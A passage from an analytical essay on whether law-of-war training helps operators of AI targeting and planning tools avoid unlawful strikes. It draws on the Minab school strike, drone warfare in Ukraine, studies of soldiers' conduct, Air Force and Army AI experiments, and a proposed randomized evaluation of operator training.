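Time was short partly because the administration demanded an overwhelming first blow. Suppose an imagery analyst needs half an hour to compare a building with a recent photograph. Checking 1,000 fixed targets would take 500 hours, or about three days for a team of 20 working eight-hour shifts. Armed forces under sudden attack may not have three days, but the United States chose when to start. According to Aydogan's summary, analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until later. That order makes sense for finding targets, because missile launchers move, but it delays checks on whether a building's use has changed, and this building was unlawful to attack because of its use.

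### Error or violation in Minab

A UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found the United States had failed to update its intelligence and confirm that the building was a military objective, and had acted recklessly, "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

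The two journalistic accounts also bear on whether the commanders who approved this target were aware of the risk. They may have been if they had seen a warning about the target's record, but if they sincerely expected software to catch old data, they may have been careless without knowing it. The mission says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas Bloomberg's sources say the building was on the list because of an outdated classification. A recent tip about a person's location calls for a different check from an old record of a building's classification.

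Some lawyers doubt the mission's reasoning for its war-crime finding. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticises that reasoning, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, writes that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The evidence is considerably stronger that the United States failed to take feasible precautions, which can be a violation without being a crime. The fence and the football pitch were visible in commercial satellite images, and the school operated openly.

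### Ukraine: drones that finish an attack alone

Ukraine has decision-support systems too, including Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine data from battlefield sensors and make recommendations. But small attack drones have had a more visible effect on the war. Pilots fly most of them by watching live video, and jamming often cuts the radio link shortly before impact. Both sides have therefore fitted some drones with software for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a target on the video, and the software steers the drone towards it even if the link fails.

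Such a drone would normally count as semi-autonomous, since the pilot selects the target. If the link fails when the drone is 500 metres from the target and flying at 100 kilometres an hour, it arrives 18 seconds later. In that time someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about 25 metres, enough to leave a house and reach a military vehicle parked outside. Pilots can be trained to look for people nearby before they mark a target, but training cannot help them respond to someone who appears after the link has failed.

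Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that software of this kind could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. These figures measure how often drones hit the target the pilot chose, not how often that target was lawful.

### Drone attacks on civilians around Kherson

In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that Russian forces had been using short-range drones against civilians since July 2024 in and around Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro river from Russian-occupied territory. The attacks had killed almost 150 civilians and injured hundreds more. They hit people on foot, on bicycles and in cars, as well as ambulances.

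The commission concluded that the attacks amounted to the crime against humanity of murder and the war crime of attacking civilians. It relied heavily on what the pilots could see. The drones sent back live video, and pilots followed individual people before striking them or dropping explosives on them. Russian Telegram channels published many of the recordings. Mistaken identification is a poor explanation for a pattern of attacks that continued for months while pilots watched their victims. In October 2025 the commission extended its findings to neighbouring regions and added the crime of forcible transfer, because the attacks had driven people from their homes. Russia denies targeting civilians and has not cooperated with the commission.

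These attacks are evidence that neither an operator's skill nor a human in the loop is a safeguard in itself. The pilots were practiced enough to steer a small drone into a moving car and, unlike a Patriot crew with a minute to decide, they had a clear view and could turn away. The attacks are not evidence that AI makes violations more likely, because most of the drones were under a pilot's direct control.

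When a pilot intends to hit civilians, better technical training increases the harm. A pilot who hits the chosen target with 75 of every 100 drones, instead of 15, hits five times as many civilians. The same improvement would help a pilot who attacks only soldiers, and might spare civilians because fewer drones would miss. The effect of a course in flying or in recognising vehicles on compliance therefore depends on what the pilot wants and what commanders order or tolerate.

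### Why these wars cannot show an effect of training

To find out whether training reduced errors in these wars, researchers would need to know how many errors there were. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators in May that there was one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used against Iran. That figure counts only open investigations, and an official quoted by The Intercept (2026) spoke of "hundreds of cases" from Iran for Central Command's reduced civilian-harm staff to work through. If there were only one error, the rate would be less than 0.01 percent, but if 200 cases proved to be errors, it would be about one for every 68 munitions. Errors per munition is also an imperfect measure, because a single mistake can involve several munitions, as in the attack on the school, which used two missiles.

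Another weakness of death counts is that they combine people who died because someone identified the wrong target with people whose deaths planners expected and accepted. Training operators to recognise targets could reduce only the first group. For example, the Pentagon's report to Congress for 2025 includes three strikes in Yemen that killed 153 civilians and injured 243, according to the *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* from Senator Reed's office. Up to 80 of those deaths came from an attack on the fuel port of Ras Isa.

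Nobody has published a study comparing Maven users who took one course with similar users who took another. Comparing the wars would not isolate the effect of training, because the enemy, the population density and the willingness to accept civilian deaths also differ. It is also unsettled whether AI itself makes targeting more or less lawful. Shereshevsky points out that it could help armed forces distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones, or could produce huge numbers of wrong targets that nobody examines properly, and that theory alone cannot show which happens in practice.

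Secret rules of engagement make individual cases hard to classify. If an attack in Gaza killed 15 civilians along with a junior militant, outsiders could not tell from the deaths whether an analyst had missed the civilians or had counted them correctly and stayed within the limit on civilian deaths. Missing them could be a failure of training. But if the analyst had followed the training and the rules, the legal question would be about the limit itself.

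Human Rights Watch (2026) noted in March that American forces had improved their targeting in recent years by using several intelligence sources, consulting advisers on the civilian environment and confirming that targets were lawful. The Pentagon then cut the advisers, expanded its use of Maven and attacked 1,000 targets in a day. Because these changes came together, nobody can tell from Minab how much each contributed.

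Central Command has since restored a handful of its civilian-harm posts, according to Straight Arrow News. Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. Users who expect Maven to detect old data are therefore now partly right, and a course based on the mistakes of February would have to teach them which old data it still misses.

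## Whether teaching the law of war changes conduct

Armies taught the law of war long before they had software that recommends targets. Over the past two decades, researchers have studied whether this teaching affects soldiers' conduct toward civilians, though almost none of their studies involve such software.

### What soldiers in Iraq reported

In 2006 the US Army added questions about battlefield ethics to its regular mental health survey of troops in Iraq. General George Casey, who commanded the coalition forces, had requested an ethics assessment, according to *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics*. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* reported that only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. About one in ten said they had mistreated civilians or damaged property unnecessarily,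 and more than a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life.

The results came out in May 2007, and Casey's successor, General David Petraeus, responded with a letter to the troops. "Adherence to our values distinguishes us from our enemy," he wrote, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*. The Army ran its next survey that September and October, and its *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008) compares the two years, with estimates for junior enlisted men nine months into a deployment.

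| | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Considered their training on treating civilians adequate | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Had insulted or cursed civilians | 34.6% | 33.0% |
| Had damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Had hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| Said their unit had "modified" the rules of engagement | 10.0% | 7.4% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 45.5% | 41.2% |

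Soldiers were slightly happier with their training, but they reported treating civilians about as badly as before and were less willing to report a killing. A military that judged its ethics course by asking students whether the training was adequate would have recorded an improvement. In both years, about 80 percent of soldiers remembered being trained in the proper treatment of civilians, so ordinary briefings had evidently not prevented a good deal of misconduct.

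The figures are better for comparing years than for estimating how common misconduct was. Nobody had validated the ethics questions, and local commanders and medical staff chose who took part, partly based on which soldiers were free that day.

### A battlefield-ethics programme in one brigade

The general in charge of one division in Iraq responded to the 2007 results by ordering new training for everyone under his command. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2011) assessed the training in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers.

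The training took 60 to 90 minutes. Leaders showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, then used a script to discuss looting, the killing of civilians, the rules of engagement and the reporting of misconduct. Starting with senior leaders, each rank taught the one directly below it, so soldiers heard the message from the people who gave them orders.

The researchers compared two anonymous surveys. The first covered 397 soldiers three to four months into a 15-month deployment. The second went to 500 randomly chosen soldiers from the same brigade three to four months after the training, and 421 agreed to take part. Each survey asked about conduct over roughly three months.

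| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had insulted or cursed civilians | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Had damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Had seen a comrade mistreat a civilian | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Had hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Said their unit had ignored the rules of engagement | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Had met ethical situations they did not know how to handle | 30.0% | 11.2% |
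| Would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 41.6% | 64.4% |

These are large changes for about an hour of discussion. However, the declines in hitting or kicking and in ignoring the rules of engagement, both closer to violations of the law of war than swearing is, were not statistically significant. After the training, more than a third of soldiers still did not say they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person.

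### What else could explain the improvement

The researchers had no untrained brigade for comparison, so anything else that changed between the surveys could account for some of the difference. Warner and colleagues argue that the passage of time should have increased misconduct, because soldiers who had been in Iraq longer generally reported more of it. In the Army's 2007 report, however, reported misconduct rose until about the ninth month of a deployment and then declined, and exposure to combat did not explain the decline. The second survey of the brigade covered roughly the eighth to the twelfth month, so part of the improvement might have happened anyway. Timing probably doesn't explain all of it, because problems that followed this kind of curve were generally still more common at the end of a deployment than at the beginning.

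A lull in the fighting could also explain why the second group of soldiers reported less misconduct. Warner and colleagues found that combat exposure was the strongest predictor of misconduct and accounted for most of the additional misconduct reported by soldiers with post-traumatic stress disorder. The second group had seen somewhat more combat than the first over the whole deployment, but the conduct questions covered only the latest three months, when fighting may have slowed. In the first survey, 50 percent of soldiers had been attacked or ambushed at some point in the deployment. About seven months later, the figure was 51 percent. It should have risen further if attacks had continued at the same pace, unless they kept hitting the same soldiers. However, the share who had fired their weapons rose from 19 to 26 percent, which suggests that the fighting had not slowed.

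Soldiers may also have become less honest in their answers. Their leaders had just told them what conduct was expected, and a medical provider from their own unit handed them the survey. Concealment alone could explain the figures on property only if nearly two-thirds of the soldiers who would earlier have admitted causing damage hid it on an anonymous form, which is a large share, though not an impossible one. Complaints from Iraqis or claims for compensation would have been a useful check.

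The significance tests treated each soldier as an independent observation, although soldiers in one company patrol the same streets under the same officers. If company membership explained 5 percent of the variation in conduct, the 421 soldiers would provide about as much information as 210 independent ones. The fall in property damage would still be hard to attribute to chance, but the fall in insults would be borderline significant.

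The programme probably did some good, but how much is uncertain. The change in willingness to report is the most persuasive result, because it ran against the trend elsewhere in Iraq. The effect of the lesson also cannot be separated from the effect of attention from the commander who ordered it. Warner and colleagues give more credit to the leaders' discussions than to the film clips.

The Army could have tested the programme again in its 2009 survey, which selected platoons at random, a considerable improvement. But *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) VI* (2009) has no section on how soldiers treated civilians. It rated progress on an earlier recommendation to revise and validate ethics training as "amber" and noted that soldiers received specific training only before deployment, not in Iraq.

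### Knowledge, orders and comrades

The Red Cross has published two major studies of why soldiers who know the rules might break them. For the first, *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004), the social psychologist Muñoz-Rojas and the Red Cross delegate Frésard drew on interviews with fighters from Bosnia, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of Congo. Most fighters accepted humanitarian principles in general but found reasons why the principles did not apply to them. For example, they blamed the enemy for starting it or said they were following orders. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard recommended teaching the law as firm rules, backed by clear orders and punishment, and relying less on appeals to morality.

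The ICRC's *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018) gives more weight to socialisation, the process by which members of a group adopt its rules as their own. Six scholars and the ICRC spent two years studying state militaries and armed groups in five countries. They found that soldiers are more likely to show restraint when they see it as part of who they are as well as a legal duty.

| | 2004 study | 2018 study |
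|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the law | Necessary, but people who accept the rules still break them | More effective when combined with the values behind the law |
| Orders | Clear orders and punishment are central | Important in hierarchical forces, less so in loosely organised groups |
| Comrades | Conformity can draw people into violations | Conformity can encourage violations or restraint |
| Intensity of training | Not a main subject | Matters, along with the method and the instructor |

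Both studies reject the idea that teaching soldiers the rules is enough. *Towards effective military training in international humanitarian law* describes that idea as a past assumption behind states' treaty duties to teach the law. The studies differ mainly on whether training should appeal to a soldier's values. Neither can settle that question by experiment, because neither assigned some units to lessons on rules and others to lessons on values.

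In experiments on peer pressure for the 2018 research, political scientist Andrew Bell surveyed soldiers in Australia and the Philippines, varying whether 25, 50 or 75 percent of a soldier's peers held a given opinion about a hypothetical operation. In the Australian survey of more than 400 soldiers, a legal assessment combined with comrades' opinions moved officers most towards restraint, according to The Cove. Enlisted soldiers responded less to both. That matters for AI-assisted targeting if officers receive the legal advice and enlisted analysts do most of the checking.

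In *What Are the Roots of Restraint?*, Bell also reports that a mixture of briefings, classroom discussion, case studies and field exercises was best at instilling norms of restraint. Researchers did not observe whether the soldiers behaved differently in battle.

### Longer training for American officers

Bell has since examined whether more training has more effect. US Army officers can train for four years at West Point, part-time at a civilian university through the Reserve Officer Training Corps (ROTC), or for three months at Officer Candidate School. All three programs teach the same standards, but West Point spends many more hours on them.

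Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, reports a survey of 1,126 trainees who were starting or finishing one of these programmes. One question was whether they would risk their own unit's safety to limit civilian deaths. New trainees in all three programmes were undecided or put their own soldiers first. Trainees finishing the two shorter programmes gave similar answers, while those finishing West Point gave priority to civilians.

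Inkstick's *How to Train Your Dragon* reports that after less intensive, part-time training in ROTC, seniors were less willing than first-year students to kill civilians to accomplish a mission, but just as willing to kill them to save soldiers. The training could apparently persuade people to give up some military advantage, but not to accept more danger to their comrades.

Bell also surveyed civilian students, whose views stayed about the same through university, so growing up does not explain the change at West Point. The kind of person who enters does not explain it either, since new cadets' views resembled those in the other programmes. But the survey compared different people at the start and the finish, and those who left early may have thought differently from those who stayed. Final-year cadets have also had four years to learn which answer the Army prefers, and may have given it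 for that reason. Bell uses "IHL training" to cover law, ethics and military values together, and life at a military academy involves much more than lessons on the law, so the results cannot show what extra hours of law alone would achieve.

To measure conduct more directly, Bell asked veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about the officers who had led them. They reported that West Point graduates enforced the law of war more than other officers did, but enforced other rules about equally. If the veterans had simply admired West Point graduates, they would probably have rated them higher on everything. However, the two groups of officers showed no statistically significant difference in how much they promoted ethical values or prioritized protecting civilians.

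Veterans who said their leaders stressed protecting civilians also said their units gave it much higher priority. The relationship remained after Bell allowed for enemy threat, discipline, morale, population density and other factors. But the same veteran answered both questions, often years later, and someone with fond memories of a unit may rate both its leaders and its soldiers too favorably. The survey also asked about priorities and did not count civilians harmed.

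There is good evidence that cadets' attitudes change at West Point, and some evidence that units follow leaders who care about civilians. The evidence that West Point graduates are more often such leaders is weaker, which weakens the argument that West Point's teaching protects civilians. Bell's results are still the best available reason to expect more from sustained education than from an annual briefing.

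### Afghanistan after the tactical directives

Unlike the surveys, the evidence from Afghanistan includes a count of civilian deaths. American and allied airstrikes killed large numbers of villagers in 2008 and early 2009, which angered the Afghan government. Commanders issued a series of tactical directives, which were orders on when troops could use force. In the best known, issued in July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal told leaders to limit airstrikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be, and to consider withdrawing instead when they could do so safely.

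The UN mission in Afghanistan counted civilians killed by international and Afghan government forces. International forces carried out nearly all the airstrikes.

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from airstrikes | 552 | 359 | 171 |
| Other deaths | 276 | 237 | 269 |
| Total | 828 | 596 | 440 |

The total fell by almost half while the number of international troops roughly doubled. Deaths from airstrikes fell by 381, nearly all of the overall drop of 388. If better knowledge of the law had been the main cause, one would expect deaths on the ground to fall clearly too. They barely changed, although the number per soldier probably fell, since there were twice as many troops. The pattern fits the orders better, because the directives restricted airstrikes most. Pilots had also learned the rules of distinction and proportionality before 2009. The law hadn't changed, but commanders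 now forbade some attacks they had previously allowed.

The directives came with other measures. In 2008 the international force had set up a cell to track civilian casualties, and commanders investigated incidents more closely. Larry Lewis, an analyst who led much of the American military's research on civilian casualties, found that troops had mistaken civilians for fighters in about half of the cases in which American forces harmed civilians. The military used this research to revise its guidance and its pre-deployment training. Lewis also reported no sign that the greater care had made operations less effective or led to more soldiers' deaths.

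Training was therefore one part of a system in which people recorded mistakes, looked for patterns, changed the orders and then taught the new ones. It plausibly helped, because a pilot has to practise deciding when to break off an attack. But the changes overlapped, so the yearly totals cannot show how much training contributed.

Using classified data from the war for mid-2010 to mid-2011, Lewis found that a drone strike was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a crewed aircraft. Sarah Holewinski, a campaigner for civilians in war who wrote with Lewis about the problem, argued that jet pilots had done better because they had received clear directives and training on protecting civilians. Her explanation is plausible, and it counts against the idea that watching for longer through a better camera is enough to protect civilians. But drones and jets may have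 attacked different kinds of target, so a fair test would have to compare similar strikes by crews with different training.

In Iraq, Petraeus wrote a letter appealing to soldiers' values, and a few months later they reported much the same conduct as before. In Afghanistan, McChrystal issued a directive telling leaders to limit one specific kind of attack, and deaths from such attacks fell by more than two-thirds in two years. The wars and the measures differ too much for a firm conclusion, but a commander who wanted quick results would have good reason to start with a specific order.

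### What carries over to AI-assisted operations

Soldiers could recognise most of the misconduct in the Iraq surveys without help. A soldier who kicks a detained farmer knows that the farmer is there and that the kick is unnecessary. A lesson can remind the soldier that it is wrong, and a sergeant can make clear that it will have consequences. The same applies to operators who see civilians on a video feed and attack them anyway, as Russian drone pilots did around Kherson, provided their commanders want them to stop.

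An analyst may know the rule of distinction perfectly and still approve a strike on a clinic, believing the attack is lawful, because a database calls the clinic a barracks. Suppose that a course in the law prevents 60 percent of the unlawful or mistaken attacks in which operators understand what is in front of them, and none of those in which software has misled them. The course would then prevent 48 of 100 such attacks in a military whose operators understand the facts in 80 of them, but only 12 in a military whose operators understand the facts in 20. The course is equally good in both cases, but the second military makes far more errors that the course cannot prevent.

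That calculation slightly undervalues legal training, which can also teach people to question the facts. The duty to verify a target gives an analyst a reason to ask when somebody last checked the building, and the rule on doubt covers what to do if nobody knows. Such lessons mainly make the analyst readier to reject a target and do less to help them distinguish a clinic from a barracks. They are most useful when the screen shows the age and source of the information and the analyst has time to request more. An analyst with 20 seconds and only the label "military" has little information to apply the rules to.

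Bell found that part-time training made cadets more willing to sacrifice a mission for civilians, but not to sacrifice their own unit's safety. An analyst reviewing a list of buildings at a distant headquarters usually has to weigh civilians only against the mission, so even modest teaching might have more effect there than on an infantry patrol. That advantage would shrink if the analyst were choosing targets to protect troops under fire.

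The influence of comrades may be harder to reproduce among analysts who approve targets. Soldiers on patrol can see a friend hit someone, and after Warner's programme more of them said they would report it. A careless approval takes a few seconds and looks like a careful one, so colleagues in the same room may not know about it unless somebody reviews the records of what the analyst opened before clicking. But if everyone else clears 50 targets an hour, they will notice the analyst who stops to order a new photograph.

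## What military exercises measure and what a test of training would need

Military exercises combine professional operators, new software and tight time limits, which experiments on students and surveys of infantry do not. The American armed forces have held exercises with AI planning and targeting tools since 2020. They have published figures for speed, the number of options and sometimes the share of plans that would work.

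### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force began a series of two-week events, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in Las Vegas in 2025. At each event, programmers from several companies and one military team build tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and assign weapons during a fight. The battle managers then work through simulated problems.

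In the first event, American and Canadian personnel completed one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the tools made decisions seven times faster, tripled the number of valid solutions, and made errors about as often as people did. But the staff had already practised on the first scenario by the time they used the AI. The organisers could have removed this advantage by having half the staff start with the AI.

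In the second event, in July 2025, software and human teams had to choose a weapon for each target. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while a human team took 16 minutes to produce three. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) adds that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to that of people. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid. If only 70 percent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be faulty, and a person reading them all within the hour would have 0.6 seconds for each.

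Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told The War Zone that people would have to check such plans for the foreseeable future. His example of a bad plan was one that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. An experienced battle manager would probably catch that, because it is a mistake about weapons. The same person might not notice that a plan sends a suitable weapon against a building whose use has changed.

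The Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), reports that at the third event, in September 2025, the software generated plans in under a minute and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

The Air Force compared the best of several tools with typical human performance and did not publish the other tools' scores. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) gives further reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, and one participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. The company with the best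 tool had also reformatted all the briefing material so its software could read it. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The 48 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how trained staff perform on familiar work. It fits the evidence that training helps people mainly with what they have practised. But no group in the experiment had practised these problems, so the experiment cannot show how much practice would have helped.

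The published comparison also has no score for people and software working together. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that people and machines together would outperform either alone. To test that, the Air Force would need to also score the plans that staff approved after seeing the software's suggestions. Henley reports that operators trusted the tools more as the event went on. Their trust may have been justified, but the Air Force did not say how many faulty plans operators accepted.

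In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment, called MASH, that combined tools from the first three events. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a battle manager said the team could complete five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. During that week the team had gained practice and the programmers had improved the tools. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way.

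The next DASH event came closest to a test of compliance. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the rules of engagement changed while the operators were working, and that software recorded how each run proceeded. The organisers knew when the rules had changed, so they could have counted the plans that broke the new ones, but Henley gives no such count.

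### Twenty people doing the work of 2,000

The best-known figure about Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In the first exercise, in 2020, troops used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Later exercises covered everything from finding possible targets to firing live rounds at practice targets.

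*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that the corps matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Probasco's team interviewed participants and attended one exercise, but considered the system's details unsuitable for publication. An exercise also lacks enemy fire and civilians living near the targets, which affects the comparison with a war.

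"Performance" here mainly means efficiency. Probasco writes that General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged progress by how efficiently it could target. By that standard, a cell of 20 that approved as many targets as its predecessor would still look successful even if it approved twice as many wrong ones. The soldiers practised filtering possible targets down to lawful ones, so the Army could have scored that step separately.

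Army leaders hope that units using Maven will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared the work equally and did nothing else, each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. That is longer than the 20-second reviews reported from Gaza, but too short to get a new photograph of a building.

Probasco also found some evidence that operators adjusted their reliance on the system to its accuracy. They switched algorithms off when they noticed that accuracy had fallen, and soldiers traced one decline to changing weather and worked with the developers to restore accuracy. But these accounts come from interviews, and people can't report failures they didn't notice. The soldiers had also worked beside the developers in 90-day cycles of testing and improvement, which gave them an unusual chance to learn the system's weaknesses.

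Most future users will learn in other ways. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes plans for a standard eight-hour operator course. The Army taught the future instructors from 23 to 27 February 2026, and the war with Iran began the next day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write in *Beyond Targeting* (2026) that training, certification and good interfaces could at least partly address automation bias. They add that the effect of such systems on civilian harm will depend largely on how well leaders implement and oversee them.

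### The Army's COA-GPT trial

COA-GPT uses language models to draft courses of action, which are alternative plans for a commander to choose from. Its developers first tested it in a military version of the video game StarCraft II. Their paper, *COA-GPT* (2024), reports that the system produced sound plans faster than a human expert and other learning algorithms. Winning the game does not establish that a plan is lawful.

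The Army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, that ran from 17 to 29 July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) says the software could shorten planning from days or hours to seconds. The Army published the article on 24 July, five days before the exercise ended, and it doesn't report how many plans were workable or faulty. The laboratory behind COA-GPT still intends to study which new skills planners will need, so a course for the software's users would have little research to draw on.

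A test of general-purpose models provides better evidence about the faults of AI planning. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, gave twenty models the documents for ten imaginary crises and asked for a mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before proposing solutions. Military planners had written 1,257 requirements for the answers, and the best model met 62 percent of them. Six in ten of the models' failures were omissions, and only about 2 percent were wrong or unsupported statements. The models did best on requirements about the limits an operation must respect, meeting 72 percent of them.

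The omissions matter for training because people who check a plan tend to look for mistakes in what it contains. An operator might confirm every sentence of an AI-written plan and not notice that it leaves out the people living near the target. A course for COA-GPT's users would therefore have to include practice with incomplete plans as well as wrong ones.

The published accounts of DASH, Scarlet Dragon and the COA-GPT trial include no scores for legal compliance and no comparisons of trained and untrained operators. A "tactically valid" plan is not necessarily lawful. A plan with the right bomb, enough fuel and a safe route could meet the tactical standard even if its target was a barracks that had become a clinic.

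### An assurance case for trained operators

Engineers who have to show that a nuclear plant or a railway is safe enough to run often write an assurance case, which consists of a precise claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The argument is easy to leave out. A certificate is evidence that an operator passed a course, but it supports a claim about unlawful attacks only if passing the course makes operators refuse to carry them out.

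The claim "trained operators reject unlawful recommendations" is too vague for an assurance case, because it could mean that they reject nearly all of them or just a few. A usable version might be that operators who passed the course in the past year and review up to 50 recommendations an hour from the current software reject at least 80 percent of unlawful recommendations and at most 10 percent of lawful ones. These figures are examples, but a government would have to choose some before it could know whether the claim was true.

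| Step in the argument | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The people at the screen have passed the course | Armed services keep training records, but the public cannot match them to particular operations | Partly supported |
| The course covers the ways this software fails | Patriot courses now include past failures, but little is public about courses on targeting software | Unsupported |
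| Operators can see that a recommendation is unlawful | A second camera reveals some errors, but an old database entry may look normal | Partly supported |
| The course makes operators reject more unlawful recommendations without rejecting lawful ones at the same rate | A brief explanation helped students reject an automated aid's wrong directives, but nobody has published such a test with military operators and unlawful targets | Unsupported |
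| The benefit lasts for months and survives fatigue and haste | The training experiments tested people soon after the lesson | Unsupported |
| A refusal stops the attack | This depends on commanders and procedures, and no count is public | Unsupported |

The military may have unpublished evidence. An assurance case would still help Pentagon officials work out which evidence to ask for before they approve a weapon or a training course.

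It would also make them consider how the steps combine. Suppose operators catch 60 percent of detectable errors on the last day of the course and 45 percent six months later. If only 70 percent of unlawful recommendations leave any sign on the screen, and operators catch none of the others, then six months after the course they would catch about 32 percent of all unlawful recommendations (0.70 × 0.45). An official who had seen only the last-day test might expect them to catch 60 percent.

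A good assurance case also records evidence against its claim. For operator training, that evidence would include the experience of the Patriot crews of 2003, who had been trained to trust the system.

### A test that could fill the gaps

The Army's new Maven course would be convenient to test. If instructors can train a quarter of the operators each month, the Army could draw lots to decide the order. Until the last group finished, it could compare trained and untrained operators who otherwise differed only by chance, and everyone would still receive the course within four months. Operators still waiting could take an eight-hour class on something unrelated, so that extra attention from instructors would not explain any difference. The Army should compare operators tested in the same month, in case a software update changes the task.

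Both groups would then review simulated recommendations, a few of them deliberately unlawful. Some of these should contain a visible contradiction, such as a school bus labelled as an armoured vehicle. Others should require reviewers to check something, such as a two-year-old database entry. A third kind should involve a genuine military target that planners could attack only by causing excessive civilian harm. The organisers could also include some errors that leave no sign, to measure how many mistakes only better data could prevent. The simulation would have to be entirely separate from live operations, so that nobody could attack a planted target.

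The unlawful recommendations should be rare, because operators who see errors constantly will stop trusting the software, as many of the Australian trainees did. Each operator might review 200 recommendations, ten of them unlawful. At 72 seconds each, that would take four hours, long enough for some people to tire. The organisers should base the pace on records of real operations and repeat part of the test at a faster pace, since a course might help people who have two minutes for each target but not those who have 20 seconds.

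Lawyers from outside the operators' chain of command should decide beforehand which recommendations are unlawful, using only information the operators will be able to obtain. As under the law of war, they should not judge a decision by how the attack turns out. Pfaff (2026) similarly points out in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that an AI-written plan may fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed even if it rested on a spurious correlation.

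The organisers would count how often each group approved unlawful recommendations and, to rule out mere suspicion, how often it rejected lawful ones.

Staggered training would also help with the retest. Just after the last group finished the course, the Army could test that group and the first group, which would have finished about three months earlier, on new cases on the same day. If the first group did worse, its members had probably forgotten some of what they learned, and the difference would help the Army estimate how often they needed a refresher.

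Even a good simulation cannot show what operators do in war, so the last part of the test would use logs from real operations. The logs should record what an operator opened before approving a target, how long the review took, whether a commander reversed a refusal, and what the attack hit. Probasco reports that Maven already handles approval requests digitally and can store damage assessments, so some of these data may be in one place. Lawyers should then review a random sample of approvals, because reviewing only the attacks that led to complaints would miss violations in places where nobody survived to complain or nobody knew how.

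### How many decisions a test needs

A clean record can be weak evidence of a low violation rate. If one engagement in 100 is a violation, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent engagements is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A military with no violations in 300 engagements can therefore be 95 percent confident only that its true rate is below about 1 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, another 10,000 engagements would include about 100 violations. The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of engagements, so lowering it to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 engagements without a violation.

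Detecting an improvement takes even more. The usual formula for the number of independent decisions in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

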